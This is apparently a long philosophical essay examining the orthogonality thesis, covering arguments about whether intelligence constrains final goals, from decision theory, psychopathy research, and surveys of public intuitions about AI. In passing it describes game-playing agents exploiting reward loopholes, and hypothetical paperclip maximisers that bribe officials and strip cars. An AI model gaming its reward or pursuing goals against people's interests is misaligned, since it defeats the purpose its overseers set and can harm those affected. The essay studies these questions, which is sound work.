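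Much of Railton's evidence comes from child development. An infant who refused to trust her eyes and memory until she had checked them would never learn anything, because she would need them to do the checking. She has to trust them first and correct her mistakes later. Railton thinks infants approach other people in the same way. Toddlers will help a stranger who is struggling with a task, without any promise of a reward, and children of three or four object to rules they think are harmful or unfair, even when an adult in charge sets them. To predict people, a child must also represent what others want and believe from a viewpoint other than her own, and moral judgement requires this too.

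Railton adds that human intelligence is largely a social achievement. Two-year-old children are reportedly about as good at solving problems alone as chimpanzees of the same age, but the children spontaneously join others in a shared task and divide the rewards, which adult chimpanzees don't do. Railton credits the resulting languages and cultures with our species' success.

This is good evidence that a child who couldn't cooperate would learn less, but it doesn't show that learning requires concern for others as a final goal. A con artist needs to be very good at knowing what people want, but doesn't have to give it any weight. Railton accepts that manipulative people can do well by exploiting a community of inquirers, but he argues that they couldn't build one. He points out that self-driving cars that pool their data would learn to drive safely much faster than cars that each use it for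 their own advantage. But a fleet of paperclip-making robots would pool its data for the same reason. Selfishness gets in the way of human cooperation because people want different things, and robots that all share the same goal wouldn't have that problem.

Railton's other evidence concerns psychopaths, people who typically lack empathy and remorse. He argues that they have serious deficits in attention, impulse control and the ability to foresee bad outcomes, even for themselves, which would help to explain why they struggle to stick to long-term plans. This account conflicts with the popular image of the psychopath as a cold and brilliant schemer. *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample* traces a similar view to Hervey Cleckley, who drew up the first formal criteria for the condition and thought that psychopaths were usually cleverer than average.

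Research on general intelligence gives his view only slight support. In *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, personality disorders, & conduct problems*, Sanchez de Ribera, Kavish and Boutwell (2018) combined 105 correlations from 27,094 people and found a correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and psychopathy. Cleckley was probably wrong, but the correlation accounts for only about 0.5% of the variation in intelligence.

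Tests of planning and self-control are closer to what Railton has in mind. Rodriguez, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The relationship between psychopathic traits and executive functioning among incarcerated men*, gave such tests to 811 men and scored separate groups of psychopathic traits:

- Men who scored high on interpersonal traits, such as glibness, manipulation and lying, did better on the verbal tests, including those that required them to suppress an automatic response.
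- Men with more antisocial traits, such as early behaviour problems and a varied criminal record, did worse on the tests of suppressing a response and on explaining proverbs.
- Callousness and shallow emotion had no reliable association with any of the scores after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.
- None of the traits reliably predicted performance on a puzzle that measures spatial planning.

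The differences were small. In the best-fitting model, age and all the traits together explained less than 7 per cent of the variation in scores.

A smaller study of offenders, *Psychopathy and Decision-Making*, found a similar pattern. Antisocial traits were associated with riskier choices in a gambling task (their correlation with the score was −0.35), but callousness and egocentricity were not. Some results are more favourable to Railton. In *Examining Associations Between Psychopathic Traits and Executive Functions in Incarcerated Violent Offenders*, a study of 214 men, emotional deficits were associated with a less efficient strategy in a spatial memory task, though the study describes the overall relationship between psychopathy and such skills as equivocal.

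The evidence therefore supports Railton much more on impulsive lawbreaking than on lack of concern for others, the trait that matters for his hypothesis. It doesn't refute him, because callous people who plan well enough to stay out of prison don't appear in these samples, and none of the tests measures the ability to build a community of inquirers. But if indifference to others damaged general problem-solving as deeply as he suggests, we would expect a clearer effect.

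Dung points out that Railton's hypothesis is consistent with the orthogonality thesis. Railton seems to argue that machines would normally acquire moral abilities on the way to superintelligence, which would make a dangerous superintelligence unlikely rather than impossible.

### Training skill on almost any reward

Dung holds that the orthogonality thesis itself could be refuted only by a problem-solving ability that requires a particular final goal. He thinks current AI research gives some reason to expect abilities and goals to be independent.

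Dung's evidence is reinforcement learning. Engineers write a reward function, a rule that scores what a system does, and a training process adjusts the system so that it scores higher. Dung argues that this works for more or less any reward function. Engineers can train even a large and sophisticated model to pursue something as simple as the score in a video game. Game-playing systems often find loopholes that earn points without playing the game as its designers intended, and may go round in circles indefinitely to collect them, pursuing a pointless aim with real skill.

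Dung mentions one exception, that rewards must not be too rare. A system rewarded only for finishing a long and difficult game might never finish it by chance, and so would have nothing to learn from. Engineers can reward smaller steps, but the system may then pursue those steps instead of finishing the game. Some goals are therefore much easier to train into a system than others. This counts against the strong form of the thesis, but not against the claim that a skilled agent with a strange goal could exist.

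The argument also needs a step from rewards to final goals. Like Armstrong, Dung attributes goals based on behaviour, and in that sense the reward function does seem to determine the goal. Someone with a stricter notion of a goal could object that a system might score well while wanting something that merely accompanied the reward, as a pupil with perfect marks may want praise. If so, engineers have less control over final goals than Dung's argument suggests. But this doesn't help a critic who expects intelligent systems to have good goals, since the unintended goal could be just as strange.

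A bigger gap is that video games are narrow. Dung leaves open whether a wide variety of reward functions could also produce the ability to solve many complex real-world problems. If only some could, general intelligence would limit which goals a system could have. *Orthogonality is expensive*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes full orthogonality as one end of a trade-off between generality and efficiency. A system that could serve any goal would be extremely inefficient, so real designs would give up some generality. Dung is also unsure how far his argument extends beyond reinforcement learning, partly because the final goals of other systems are harder to identify.

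His test for critics may be slightly too strict. He asks for an ability that *requires* a certain goal, and objects that in the argument from moral internalism, abilities *cause* goals. But a cause that always produced the goal would be enough. Nobody needs large muscles to take up weightlifting, but if years of heavy lifting always produced them, every experienced weightlifter would have them. Likewise, if great intelligence always produced a moral goal, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser would be impossible, even though becoming intelligent didn't require that goal. Neither Taylor nor Railton shows a connection that strong.

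### Do intelligent agents need a single final goal?

Two critics writing in 2026 object to the picture of an agent with one final goal and a general skill for reaching it. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen argues that nothing could be intelligent in the real world without a large and varied set of values. He defines values as systematic preferences and thinks their main function is to pick out what is relevant. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, so there are 30⁶⁰ (roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸) possible sequences. No computer could examine them all, and the world outside chess is far more complicated. Animals cope because evolution gave them shortcuts, such as a dislike of bitter tastes that makes them spit out a berry before it can poison them.

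Heylighen thinks that large language models cope in a similar way, because they absorb human values as well as knowledge from their training texts. He says that a model asked to design a system that made as many paperclips as possible would never suggest using human flesh. A machine that really did care only about paperclips would have to consider every possible obstacle, from termites to sunspots, and would never finish.

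However, chess programs beat every human player without examining all the sequences of moves, and their only aim is to win. They estimate which positions are promising and ignore most of the rest. On Heylighen's definition these estimates are values, but they concern means. A program rates control of the centre highly because it helps the program win. His argument shows that an intelligent agent needs many preferences about means, but the orthogonality thesis is about final goals, so using the argument against the thesis equivocates on "values". Heylighen could answer that shortcuts for chess don't carry over to open-ended problems, since he says this about shortcuts in general. He would then have to show that an agent couldn't learn better shortcuts while keeping a single aim. As for language models, Dung notes that companies train their commercial models with reinforcement learning after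 the initial training on text, so the values in the text aren't the only influence on what the models do.

Peli Grietzer's *After Orthogonality* (2026), an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, goes further and argues that rational people don't have goals. They take part in practices, such as mathematics or friendship, in which acting well now helps to bring about more good action later. Grietzer draws on the mathematician Terence Tao, who observed that good mathematics tends to lead to more good mathematics. The general formula is "promote *x* *x*-ingly". Someone committed to kindness tries to make the world kinder by being kind, not by threatening unkind people. On this account the value of the end isn't separate from the value of the means, so we can't replace the end with paperclips and leave the rest of the agent's reasoning unchanged.

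Grietzer thinks that agents like this would also be more stable than those that maximise an outcome. For example, a secret police set up to protect democracy may come to threaten it, and a government that promotes democracy only by democratic means runs less risk of this. The argument depends on a view of rational action that defenders of orthogonality don't share, but Grietzer doesn't need to persuade them, because the essay concedes that maximisers "may well be a natural type of agent" too. The argument therefore bears on which kinds of agent people should try to build, but doesn't rule out a paperclip maximiser.

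Not every practice would be good, either. Grietzer's central condition is that doing something well should reliably lead to more of it, but he admits that some forms of "anti-excellence" can also spread themselves. Piracy might be an example, since skilled pirates capture ships and treasure, which help them recruit and equip more pirates. If a brilliant agent could devote itself to piracy as readily as to mathematics, a defender of the orthogonality thesis could restate it as a claim about intelligence and practices.

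## Whether instrumental rationality is a neutral notion

Most defences of the orthogonality thesis rely on the claim that we can describe how good an agent is at reaching its ends without judging the ends. For example, we can call a pirate skilled whether or not piracy is worth doing. The claim wouldn't prove the thesis by itself. But if it is false, defenders have assumed something about ends after all, and a rationalist may ask why they assume that much and no more.

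### Do means matter only if some ends do?

Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, notes that most philosophers think it uncontroversial that reason requires us to take the means to our ends, which is called the instrumental principle. They argue about whether reason requires anything more, such as prudence or morality. She asks what makes the instrumental principle itself a requirement. In her view, empiricists who follow Hume can't explain how it could guide us, and rationalists of the kind that preceded Kant can't explain how it could motivate us.

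A smoker who resolves in the morning to quit and buys a packet in the evening illustrates both problems. If his end is whatever he wants most at the time, then in the evening his end is to smoke, and buying the packet is a good means to it. He can never break the rule that he should take the means to his ends, so the rule gives him no guidance. If the rule is instead a fact he can look up, like the boiling point of water, he might know it and still buy the packet.

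We can say he has failed only if we suppose that his resolution still had some authority over him after he stopped feeling like quitting. Korsgaard concludes that this authority comes from the agent's own autonomy, as the authority of morality does. She also concludes that reason can't require us to take the means to our ends unless it also requires us to have certain ends.

This is a serious objection to the view that rationality requires only efficiency. It also seems to be a problem for Bostrom, who describes an agent with "impeccable instrumental rationality" that may not respond to objective reasons. If no requirement is purely instrumental, it is unclear which requirements this agent meets.

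But Bostrom can describe the agent without mentioning rational requirements. Whether a drill or a stethoscope opens a safe faster is a question about the safe, with the same answer for the owner and the burglar. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason*, a defence of Kant's theory of hypothetical imperatives, likewise treats the question of which means would achieve an end as theoretical, because it concerns what is the case. A machine that answers such questions well and acts on the answers has the ability that the orthogonality thesis is about, even if it is not rationally required to do either.

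Korsgaard thinks that everyone who is subject to the instrumental principle is also subject to a principle about ends. She may be right, but a machine might be subject to neither principle and still succeed at a task such as opening a safe.

Müller and Cannon point out a problem with this reply. The decision theory behind AI's notion of intelligence is of little use for predicting human behaviour, because it is about how people ought to decide and they often don't decide that way. Yet Bostrom wants his definition for prediction. He can answer that engineers can build a system to follow a norm, which makes the norm useful for predicting what that system will do. In the same way, sheet music is a very good guide to what a player piano will play, because the piano is built to follow the notes, even though it is a poor guide to what a beginner will play.

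Even so, "good" in "good at reaching its ends" needs explaining. When we call an agent good in this sense, we compare what it achieves with what it was aiming at, so we must be able to identify the aim from something other than the achievement. Otherwise every agent would be in the position of the smoker in the evening, and no agent could ever count as failing.

### What consistency demands

Decision theory seems to make the comparison without judging anyone's aims. Its axioms are rules that preferences must satisfy to be consistent. An agent whose preferences satisfy them all chooses as if it were maximising expected utility.

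The best-known axiom is transitivity. If an agent prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, it must also prefer *a* to *c*. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, gives the example of John, who prefers tiramisu to panna cotta and panna cotta to cannoli. To satisfy the axiom, John must also prefer tiramisu to cannoli, but he could have ranked the three desserts in any other order.

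The theory also requires an agent's degrees of belief to obey the laws of probability, but it doesn't require the agent to look after itself. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an online textbook, considers someone who is "irrational" by cold-hearted and selfish standards because she cares about other people. If this is a fault, the fault is in her goals, and she may still maximise expected utility perfectly. We would have to deny this if we defined utility as her own pleasure or welfare, which is one reason not to.

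Philosophers call the view that preferences need only be consistent "moderate Humeanism". It would suit defenders of orthogonality well, because a paperclip maximiser's preferences are as consistent as anyone's, and we could recognise a bad planner by its conflicting preferences.

### Maurice's holidays

In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome argues that nobody can hold this moderate position for long. The argument uses an example from Broome's book *Weighing Goods* (1991), in which a man called Maurice makes three choices.

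| What Maurice can do | What he chooses |
|---|---|
| Stay at home or go to Rome | Home |
| Go to Rome or go mountaineering | Rome |
| Go mountaineering or stay at home | Mountaineering |

His preferences seem circular. No utility function fits them, because it would have to give home a higher number than Rome, Rome a higher number than mountaineering, and mountaineering a higher number than home.

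Maurice has an explanation. If he stayed at home when he could have gone mountaineering, he would look like a coward. Turning down Rome has no such drawback. He therefore sees four outcomes where we saw three, and we can give them numbers:

- Staying at home after turning down Rome: 4
- Going to Rome: 3
- Going mountaineering: 2
- Staying at home after turning down mountaineering: 1

He now picks the higher number every time, and the circle has gone.

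Redescribing the options like this is often fair. Mamou takes another example from the economist Amartya Sen, about a guest whose host offers two desserts and will eat whichever is left. The guest chooses a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple. When offered the two apples, the guest politely takes the small one. We wouldn't call this guest confused, because leaving the host the small apple is different from leaving her an orange.

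But the same method also works for someone who has no explanation for their choices. We can describe every outcome by what the person turned down to get it, then give a 1 to whatever they choose from each pair and a 0 to whatever they leave. Each outcome now appears in only one pair, so no set of choices can be inconsistent. Armstrong uses a similar trick in an earlier draft of his paper, where he notes that many systems of moral rules are equivalent to maximising a function that gives 1 if the agent always decides correctly and 0 otherwise. This helps someone who wants to express every goal as a utility function, but it also makes having a utility function a very easy requirement to meet.

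There seem to be two ways to answer Broome's question, "Where will it all end?" We could count two outcomes as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one of them. Or we could count them as different but require Maurice to be indifferent between them unless the difference justifies a preference. Either rule forbids some preferences no matter how well they fit with the person's other preferences, and a moderate Humean can't accept that. Broome concludes that moderate Humeans must either allow any pattern of practical preferences or give up being Humeans.

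The philosopher James Dreier tried to rescue them by asking whether Maurice really cares what he is turning down. The test is a choice between going mountaineering and staying at home having turned down Rome. Nobody could offer Maurice this choice, but if he would prefer to stay at home, his explanation is sincere. If he hadn't noticed the circle, or noticed it and didn't care, his preferences are irrational.

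Mamou doubts that Dreier's test picks out the right people, and invents Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice. She chooses mountaineering over home because she loves skiing, and Rome over mountaineering because she loves the city. But she chooses home over Rome, because she gets homesick in Rome when she could have stayed at home. Her choices seem as sensible as Maurice's, but she may well fail the test, because nothing suggests that she would rather stay at home than ski.

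Mamou's own reply is that decision theory assumes the description of a choice already includes everything the agent cares about. Leonard Savage, one of the theory's founders, required that a description of the world "leave no relevant aspect undescribed". Transitivity then does rule out some combinations of preferences, but only once we know what is relevant to Maurice, which requires a separate theory. This is probably the best reply for a defender of orthogonality, because it depends on what the agent cares about, not on what it should care about. It also means that consistency can't be the only test of whether an agent chooses well.

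### A machine that melts paperclips

Suppose a machine makes paperclips and melts down every seventh one. We could describe it as a clumsy paperclip maximiser, or as a flawless maximiser of a different goal, which is to make paperclips and melt every seventh one. If we can always choose the second kind of description, no system ever pursues its goal badly.

The orthogonality thesis is about levels of intelligence, so its defenders can't accept that every system is perfect at reaching its own goal, because then there would be only one level. Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't score agents on their own goals.

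Taylor raises a related problem in *The Obliqueness Thesis*. Perfect consistency takes so much calculation that someone who argues for orthogonality by describing perfectly consistent maximisers has already assumed extremely high intelligence. The orthogonality thesis is also supposed to cover less intelligent agents, so its defenders need to explain what those agents want when their choices don't fit any sensible utility function.

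Armstrong's test for goals, whether a system reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points, goes some way towards providing a neutral notion of instrumental rationality. A paperclip maximiser will look for more wire if someone hides its supply, whereas a toaster will do nothing to protect the bread if someone lights a fire under it. But the test depends on which outcomes count as similar. Someone could say that the toaster's goal is cold bread unless there is a fire, and that it achieves that goal with or without a fire.

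To say that a system is doing well or badly at its goal, we have to reject some descriptions of the goal as too contrived, and we need a reason for rejecting them. If the same reason ruled out making paperclips as a goal, that would be a problem for the orthogonality thesis.

### Lewis on charity

The philosopher Philip Pettit thought that decision theory had to rely on everyday psychology to determine which outcomes count as the same. David Lewis had already proposed an account of how everyday psychology works. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl but nothing about his mind, and asks how those facts settle what Karl believes and desires.

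One of his principles is that Karl's beliefs and desires should make sense of what Karl does. If Karl's arm goes up, we should credit him with beliefs and desires that made raising it the act with the highest expected utility. This leaves far too many possibilities. Karl may be hailing a taxi, or he may want to be struck by lightning and think that a raised arm attracts it.

Lewis therefore adds a principle of charity: we should represent Karl as believing and desiring what he ought to. We have to judge this by our own standards, since, he suggests, opinions we don't hold would serve us no better. He also allows for Karl's circumstances. Some single method of learning should lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly his. Some single set of basic values should likewise yield roughly our desires, given our beliefs, and roughly Karl's desires, given his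 beliefs. The fit with desires is only rough because Karl's training may have affected his basic values too, for example by teaching him to like raw eel.

A paperclip maximiser fits poorly with a strict reading of this principle. It is hard to think of basic values that would lead us to care about our friends and also lead a machine with accurate beliefs to care only about paperclips. A rationalist might conclude that no being could count as wanting only paperclips.

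But Lewis warns against applying the principle too stringently, and he balances it against others. A machine might strip cars for wire, bribe officials to keep its factories open, and predict the price of steel better than any trader. We could attribute kinder desires to it only by also attributing mad beliefs, such as that paperclips feed the hungry. Since its other beliefs are excellent, that would be uncharitable. The most charitable interpretation left is that it wants paperclips.

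The rationalist could reply that in this case no interpretation is good enough, so the machine has no desires. Lewis allows that this might even be true of Karl. But the machine would still leave the cars in pieces, and a defender could restate the orthogonality thesis in terms of whatever internal states steer the machine. The two sides would then disagree about when to use the word "desire".

Charity counts more strongly against attributing contrived goals. If nothing in the melting machine's construction or behaviour suggests an interest in the number seven, we should say that it wants paperclips and has a fault. Lewis defends a similar restriction on the meanings of words in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, arguing that reference depends partly on how eligible things are to be referred to, and that things with more natural properties are more eligible. Extending this idea to goals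 would favour "paperclips" over an arbitrary collection of objects that happened to fit the machine's behaviour. It wouldn't obviously favour human values over paperclips, since human values may need a much longer and messier description.

Other machines can provide evidence too. In his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) admitted he had put the problem "in an unduly individualistic way", as if Karl were the only one of his kind. If a thousand machines of the same model never melt anything, the one that does is probably broken.

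### When the goal is in the code

If engineers wrote the goal into the machine, we may not need charity to identify it. Suppose the melting machine contains a utility function that counts every finished paperclip, and its planner evaluates this function before each action. These are physical facts about the machine, just like the facts about Karl's particles. They are a good reason to call the melting a failure, because each melted paperclip lowers the number that the planner is supposed to raise.

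We can learn this from the code only because of how the rest of the machine uses it. Bostrom notes that an agent may not really "have" a set of motivations unless they are functionally integrated with its decision processes. If a programmer accidentally puts a minus sign between the utility function and the planner, the machine will work to prevent paperclips, regardless of the file's name.

We also have to work out what the function counts. One labelled "paperclips" might add up paperclip-shaped patches in a camera image, so a photograph of paperclips would score as well as real ones. An engineer could find this out by tracing the wiring and showing the camera some photographs, without deciding whether paperclips are worth having.

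A defence that works only for goals in the code isn't enough for Armstrong's thesis, which also covers neural networks. For these networks, the engineer would have to rely more on behaviour, together with some preference for goals that aren't contrived.

### Why doesn't evidence change desires?

Even when a machine has a separate utility function, the standard theory says that new evidence should change the machine's probabilities and generally leave its utilities alone. Vassend (2021), in *Why change your beliefs rather than your desires?*, points out that the formal theory also allows an agent to change its utilities and keep its probabilities.

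For example, a paperclip maximiser has to send a shipment by sea or by rail. Rail will deliver 50 tonnes of paperclips in any weather. A ship will deliver 100 tonnes if the sea is calm and 20 if there is a storm. The machine puts the chance of a storm at 50%, so it plans to use the ship. Then a forecast raises that chance to 75%.

| | Expected utility of sea | Expected utility of rail |
|---|---|---|
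| Before the forecast | ½ × 100 + ½ × 20 = 60 | ½ × 50 + ½ × 50 = 50 |
| After changing its probabilities | ¼ × 100 + ¾ × 20 = 40 | ¼ × 50 + ¾ × 50 = 50 |
| After changing its utilities instead | ½ × 50 + ½ × 30 = 40 | ½ × 25 + ½ × 75 = 50 |

In the last row, the machine still gives a storm a 50% chance, but it now values paperclips half as much in calm weather and one and a half times as much in a storm. It switches to rail, just as it would have if its probabilities had changed instead. The arithmetic is the same as for Taylor's two planners. *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks more broadly why this mathematical structure should describe human decisions, and why we should represent it in this particular way.

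Vassend argues that there are good reasons to update utilities as well as probabilities, and that nothing justifies updating beliefs but not desires. Müller and Cannon quote Vassend's remark that the literature seems to have completely neglected the possibility of updating the utility function. This is a little too strong, since Tesfatsion, in *"Bayes' Theorem" for Utility*, proposed a way to update an agent's objective modelled on the usual rule for updating probabilities. Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, also treated changes of preference much as the philosopher Richard Jeffrey had treated changes of belief.

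A defender could answer Vassend that beliefs must meet their own standard. Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalization*, argue that the usual rule for updating beliefs maximises expected epistemic utility, a measure of how good beliefs are as beliefs, for example how accurate they are. The machine in the last row of the table chooses rail, but it would give the wrong odds if asked about the weather. It is therefore bad at prediction, which is part of intelligence as Bostrom defines it. Predicting well requires a machine to change its beliefs in the right way in response to evidence, but places no similar requirement on its utilities.

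This answer goes beyond consistency, because it assumes that beliefs should be accurate. Rationalists can agree. A moral realist may add that desires also have a standard to meet, since some things are worth wanting and others aren't, and that evidence about this should change what an agent wants. Decision theory doesn't rule this out. It keeps utilities fixed as a modelling convention, so a defender who cites it to show that rational agents never revise their utilities begs the question against the realist. But the orthogonality thesis needs only an agent that keeps its utilities fixed, and decision theory allows for one.

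### How much the defender has to assume

The restriction that saves transitivity from being empty could be much stronger than a defender of orthogonality would want. One of Broome's rules counts two outcomes as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one. A rationalist who thinks paperclips are worthless could apply this rule to two worlds that differ only in that one contains a million more paperclips. The two worlds would count as the same outcome, so the theory couldn't express what a paperclip maximiser wants. Instrumental rationality would then exclude the maximiser, but only because the rationalist had already judged its goal when describing the options. The defender has no reason to accept that description.

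A much weaker restriction is enough to rule out the toaster's supposed goal. We can require that a goal help to explain what a system does, and what it would do in other circumstances, more simply than a list of its movements would. The goal of making paperclips easily meets this condition for the machine that strips cars and bribes officials. "Cold bread unless there is a fire" doesn't meet it, because we can explain everything the toaster does by saying that it is broken.

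Favoring simple explanations isn't perfectly neutral, because someone has to decide which explanations are simple. An extreme Humean, who would allow any pattern of preferences, might object to this as a standard of rationality. But the defender is using it to work out what a system's goal is, and can leave open whether stranger preferences would be irrational. The defender also doesn't need to claim that the machine is perfectly consistent, since Bostrom allows that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully instrumentally rational in every domain.

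Rationalists have little reason to reject such a weak restriction. They think rationality places much stricter limits on goals, but they too need to know what an agent's goal is before they can criticise it. To say that a paperclip maximiser has the wrong end, Korsgaard must first be able to identify that end without assuming it is reasonable. Parfit must be able to do the same with the Tuesday man's preference before calling it irrational.

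## Premises both sides can accept, and who has to prove what

Each side tends to treat its own view as the one that stands until someone refutes it. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis often say we should assume there is no limit on possible minds unless someone argues for one. Armstrong wants to force anyone who thinks a clever AI will find the right morality to argue for this, "rather than just assuming it as the default position". He then makes orthogonality the default, saying we can assume it until someone names a goal that no efficient agent could have and gives strong arguments for the claim. Müller and Cannon put the burden on the defenders. They write that if intelligence means the general kind that humans have, orthogonality "will need very substantial new arguments to become credible", because humans reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result.

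### Having evidence and having to produce it

The philosopher Bill Lycan has proposed a general rule that favours Armstrong. Anyone who calls something impossible, when it isn't obviously so, "owes us an argument". *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* points out that such a rule could refer to either an attitudinal burden, which is a duty to have enough evidence for what one believes, or a dialectical burden, which is a duty to produce evidence at a particular stage of an inquiry. Someone who remarks that dinosaurs are extinct needn't offer proof, and anyone who disagrees should explain why, but both need good grounds for what they believe. The paper argues that when people only want the truth, both sides have the same attitudinal burden but often different dialectical burdens, because reopening every settled question would waste time. The dialectical burden also shifts when someone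 produces good evidence.

Critics who say that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is impossible should explain why, but their failure to do so wouldn't be evidence that the machine is possible. Before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, nobody could show that a counterexample was impossible. Under Lycan's rule, a mathematician who ruled one out would have had to produce an argument. The rule would not have entitled anyone to believe that a counterexample existed, and none did. The forum writer who polled readers about the thesis similarly argues that "We know of no law that ties motivation to intelligence" is trivially true, but that the thesis needs the stronger claim that there is no such law. Many physical laws would have seemed wildly improbable to anyone who guessed at them before their discovery.

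Critics have argued that if moral realism, knowability and internalism are all true, a superintelligence that cares only about paperclips is impossible. Defenders can dispute those premises, but they can't answer the argument by repeating that the burden of proof lies with the critics.

Müller and Cannon's evidence shifts the burden of proof less than they suggest. Humans sometimes revise their goals, which refutes the claim that general intelligence prevents revision, but no defender of the orthogonality thesis needs that claim. To show that a generally intelligent paperclip maximiser is impossible, Müller and Cannon would have to show that every such agent would give up paperclips. Their evidence has more force against someone who predicts that a particular machine will keep its goal for centuries, and that person does need substantial arguments.

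The burden of proof also changes when someone has to act. *Burdens of Proof* gives the example of a man deciding whether to climb a ladder. A fall would harm him far more than staying on the ground would, so he shouldn't climb unless he has good reason to think the ladder is safe, and nobody has to show that it is unsafe. A company that relied on its machine's intelligence to make the machine good would be in the same position. This supports Danaher's advice to proceed for now as if the thesis is true.

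### From possible to likely

Lycan's rule helps only with the modest claim that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any motives. The forum writer thinks that people slide from this to two bolder claims. The first is that there is a substantial chance that AI will be unfriendly. The second, and boldest, is that we can infer almost nothing about motives from intelligence, so AI will almost certainly not share ours. Whoever makes either of these bolder claims has to support it.

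Some defenders reach the boldest claim by treating the creation of an AI as a random draw from all possible minds. Very few possible goals are compatible with human survival, they say, so we have no reason to expect an AI to have one of them. But most ways of piling up bricks produce a heap, and most houses still stand because builders don't pile bricks at random. A superintelligence would likewise come out of a long technical and commercial process, so its makers' purposes would be some evidence about its goals. This comparison doesn't show that AI will be safe, since builders know how to make houses stand and AI developers may not know how to give a machine the goals they want.

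The forum writer also lists ways intelligence and good motives might go together without any law requiring it, all of which are compatible with the modest claim. Most developers want friendly machines, and these may be about as easy to build as any others. Copying evolved brains may be the easiest route to advanced AI. Or a machine may be unable to model social behaviour well without some real sense of social responsibility.

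The wording of the thesis makes it easy to slide from "possible" to "likely". *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* interprets Bostrom's "more or less" as an indication of "what we should typically expect to be possible", which suggests both possibility and likelihood. Critics can slide from "unlikely" to "impossible". *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* dismisses paperclip scenarios as "highly unrealistic" because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. The thesis requires only that some possible minds combine great intelligence with a strange goal, so it could be true even if these scenarios are unrealistic, as they may well be.

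Yudkowsky uses a separate name, "implementation dependence", for the claim that matters most to policy, which is that some of the methods people could really use to develop AI would produce machines with good values and others would not. This claim is stronger than saying that a design is possible and weaker than predicting what people will build, and it can be supported only by studying the methods themselves.

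### Imagining a brilliant paperclip maximiser

People often defend even the modest claim by saying that we can imagine such a machine. The 2023 forum critic replied that we can also imagine a brilliant creationist, but this reply concerns only what we should expect. There is also a more general reason to doubt that everything we can imagine is possible.

Before Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, anyone could picture a computer printing out a counterexample. They were picturing the printout but not numbers that worked, because no such numbers exist. Similarly, when we imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser, we picture factories and outwitted generals, and simply stipulate that the machine is brilliant. We don't picture its reasoning, which is supposed to be far beyond ours.

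Many philosophers therefore count imaginability as good evidence of possibility only if it would survive careful reflection and full knowledge of the relevant facts. In 1700, people could imagine water without hydrogen. Chemists later discovered that water is H₂O, and on a widely held view water without hydrogen was never possible. If we understood minds completely, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser might seem as impossible as water without hydrogen, or it might seem ordinary. Being able to imagine one now is evidence that the idea is not an obvious contradiction like "married bachelor", but it is not evidence against a hidden obstacle.

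Yudkowsky considers a similar objection, that the arguments for orthogonality would also show that some brilliant mind believes 2 + 2 = 5. He concedes that the objection works against two of the arguments. One appeals to the number of possible minds. The other says that something causes a mind to prefer curing cancer to making paperclips, so a different cause could produce the opposite preference. But something also causes a mind to judge that 2 + 2 = 4, so by the same reasoning a different cause could produce a different judgment. At most, the two arguments show that some possible mind prefers paperclips and some possible mind believes 2 + 2 = 5, but those minds might be feeble.

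He thinks the comparison fails when we ask how the minds would work. A mind that got its sums wrong would soon miscount its wire, but one that preferred paperclips could predict the effects of its actions as well as any other mind. Researchers can also describe agents that accept any goal as an input, but there is no obvious equivalent for arithmetic, an agent that works well whatever it believes 2 + 2 equals. This is a better argument than the appeal to imagination because critics can inspect the proposed mechanism.

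Defenders sometimes cite clever psychopaths instead of imaginary machines. Actual cases are better evidence, because anything that exists is possible. The 2023 critic replies that clever people also disagree about philosophical questions that a superintelligence would presumably settle, so a much more intelligent psychopath might not be indifferent to others. This reply is fair, because psychopaths show only that such indifference can accompany human intelligence. Extending the claim to superintelligence requires a further argument.

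### What people expect of intelligent machines

Most people's intuitions seem to conflict with the thesis. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett report nine preregistered studies with nearly 4,000 people, mainly British, recruited online. In four pilot studies, participants read only about AI systems and generally expected more intelligent ones to be more moral. In the five main studies, they read about either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom.

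| Study | Participants | What they read | What they expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 695 | Tom or OmegaAI has very low or extremely high intelligence (or morality) | More morality from the more intelligent agent |
| 1b | 739 | A breakthrough greatly increases the agent's intelligence (or morality) | More morality after the rise in intelligence, especially from OmegaAI |
| 2a | 353 | As in 1a, but "intelligence" means only the ability to achieve one's goals | More moral competence and more moral motivation |
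| 2b | 362 | As in 1b, with the same narrow meaning | More of both, with a larger rise in motivation for OmegaAI than for Tom |
| 3 | 365 | As in 2b, but participants rate the change directly | A rise in both, about equal for Tom and OmegaAI |

Moral competence here means knowing moral norms, predicting which actions will turn out badly and explaining why they are wrong. Moral motivation means wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair. A defender of orthogonality can agree that greater intelligence brings more competence. But participants also expected it to bring more motivation, even when the researchers had defined intelligence much as Bostrom does. In study 2b, the expected rise in motivation had an effect size of 1.07 standard deviations for OmegaAI and 0.56 for Tom, and the expected rise in competence was larger.

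More intelligence generally made participants trust OmegaAI more, but its effect on perceived danger varied between studies. In study 3, participants expected the breakthrough to make OmegaAI both more trustworthy and more dangerous.

The participants said what they would expect, and nobody asked them whether a brilliant machine without moral motives could exist. Someone can expect doctors to be kind and still know that some are cruel. The results therefore show that people think intelligence and morality are related, but not that they reject Bostrom's official thesis. Myers and Everett also say that the thesis could be true or false whatever the public thinks.

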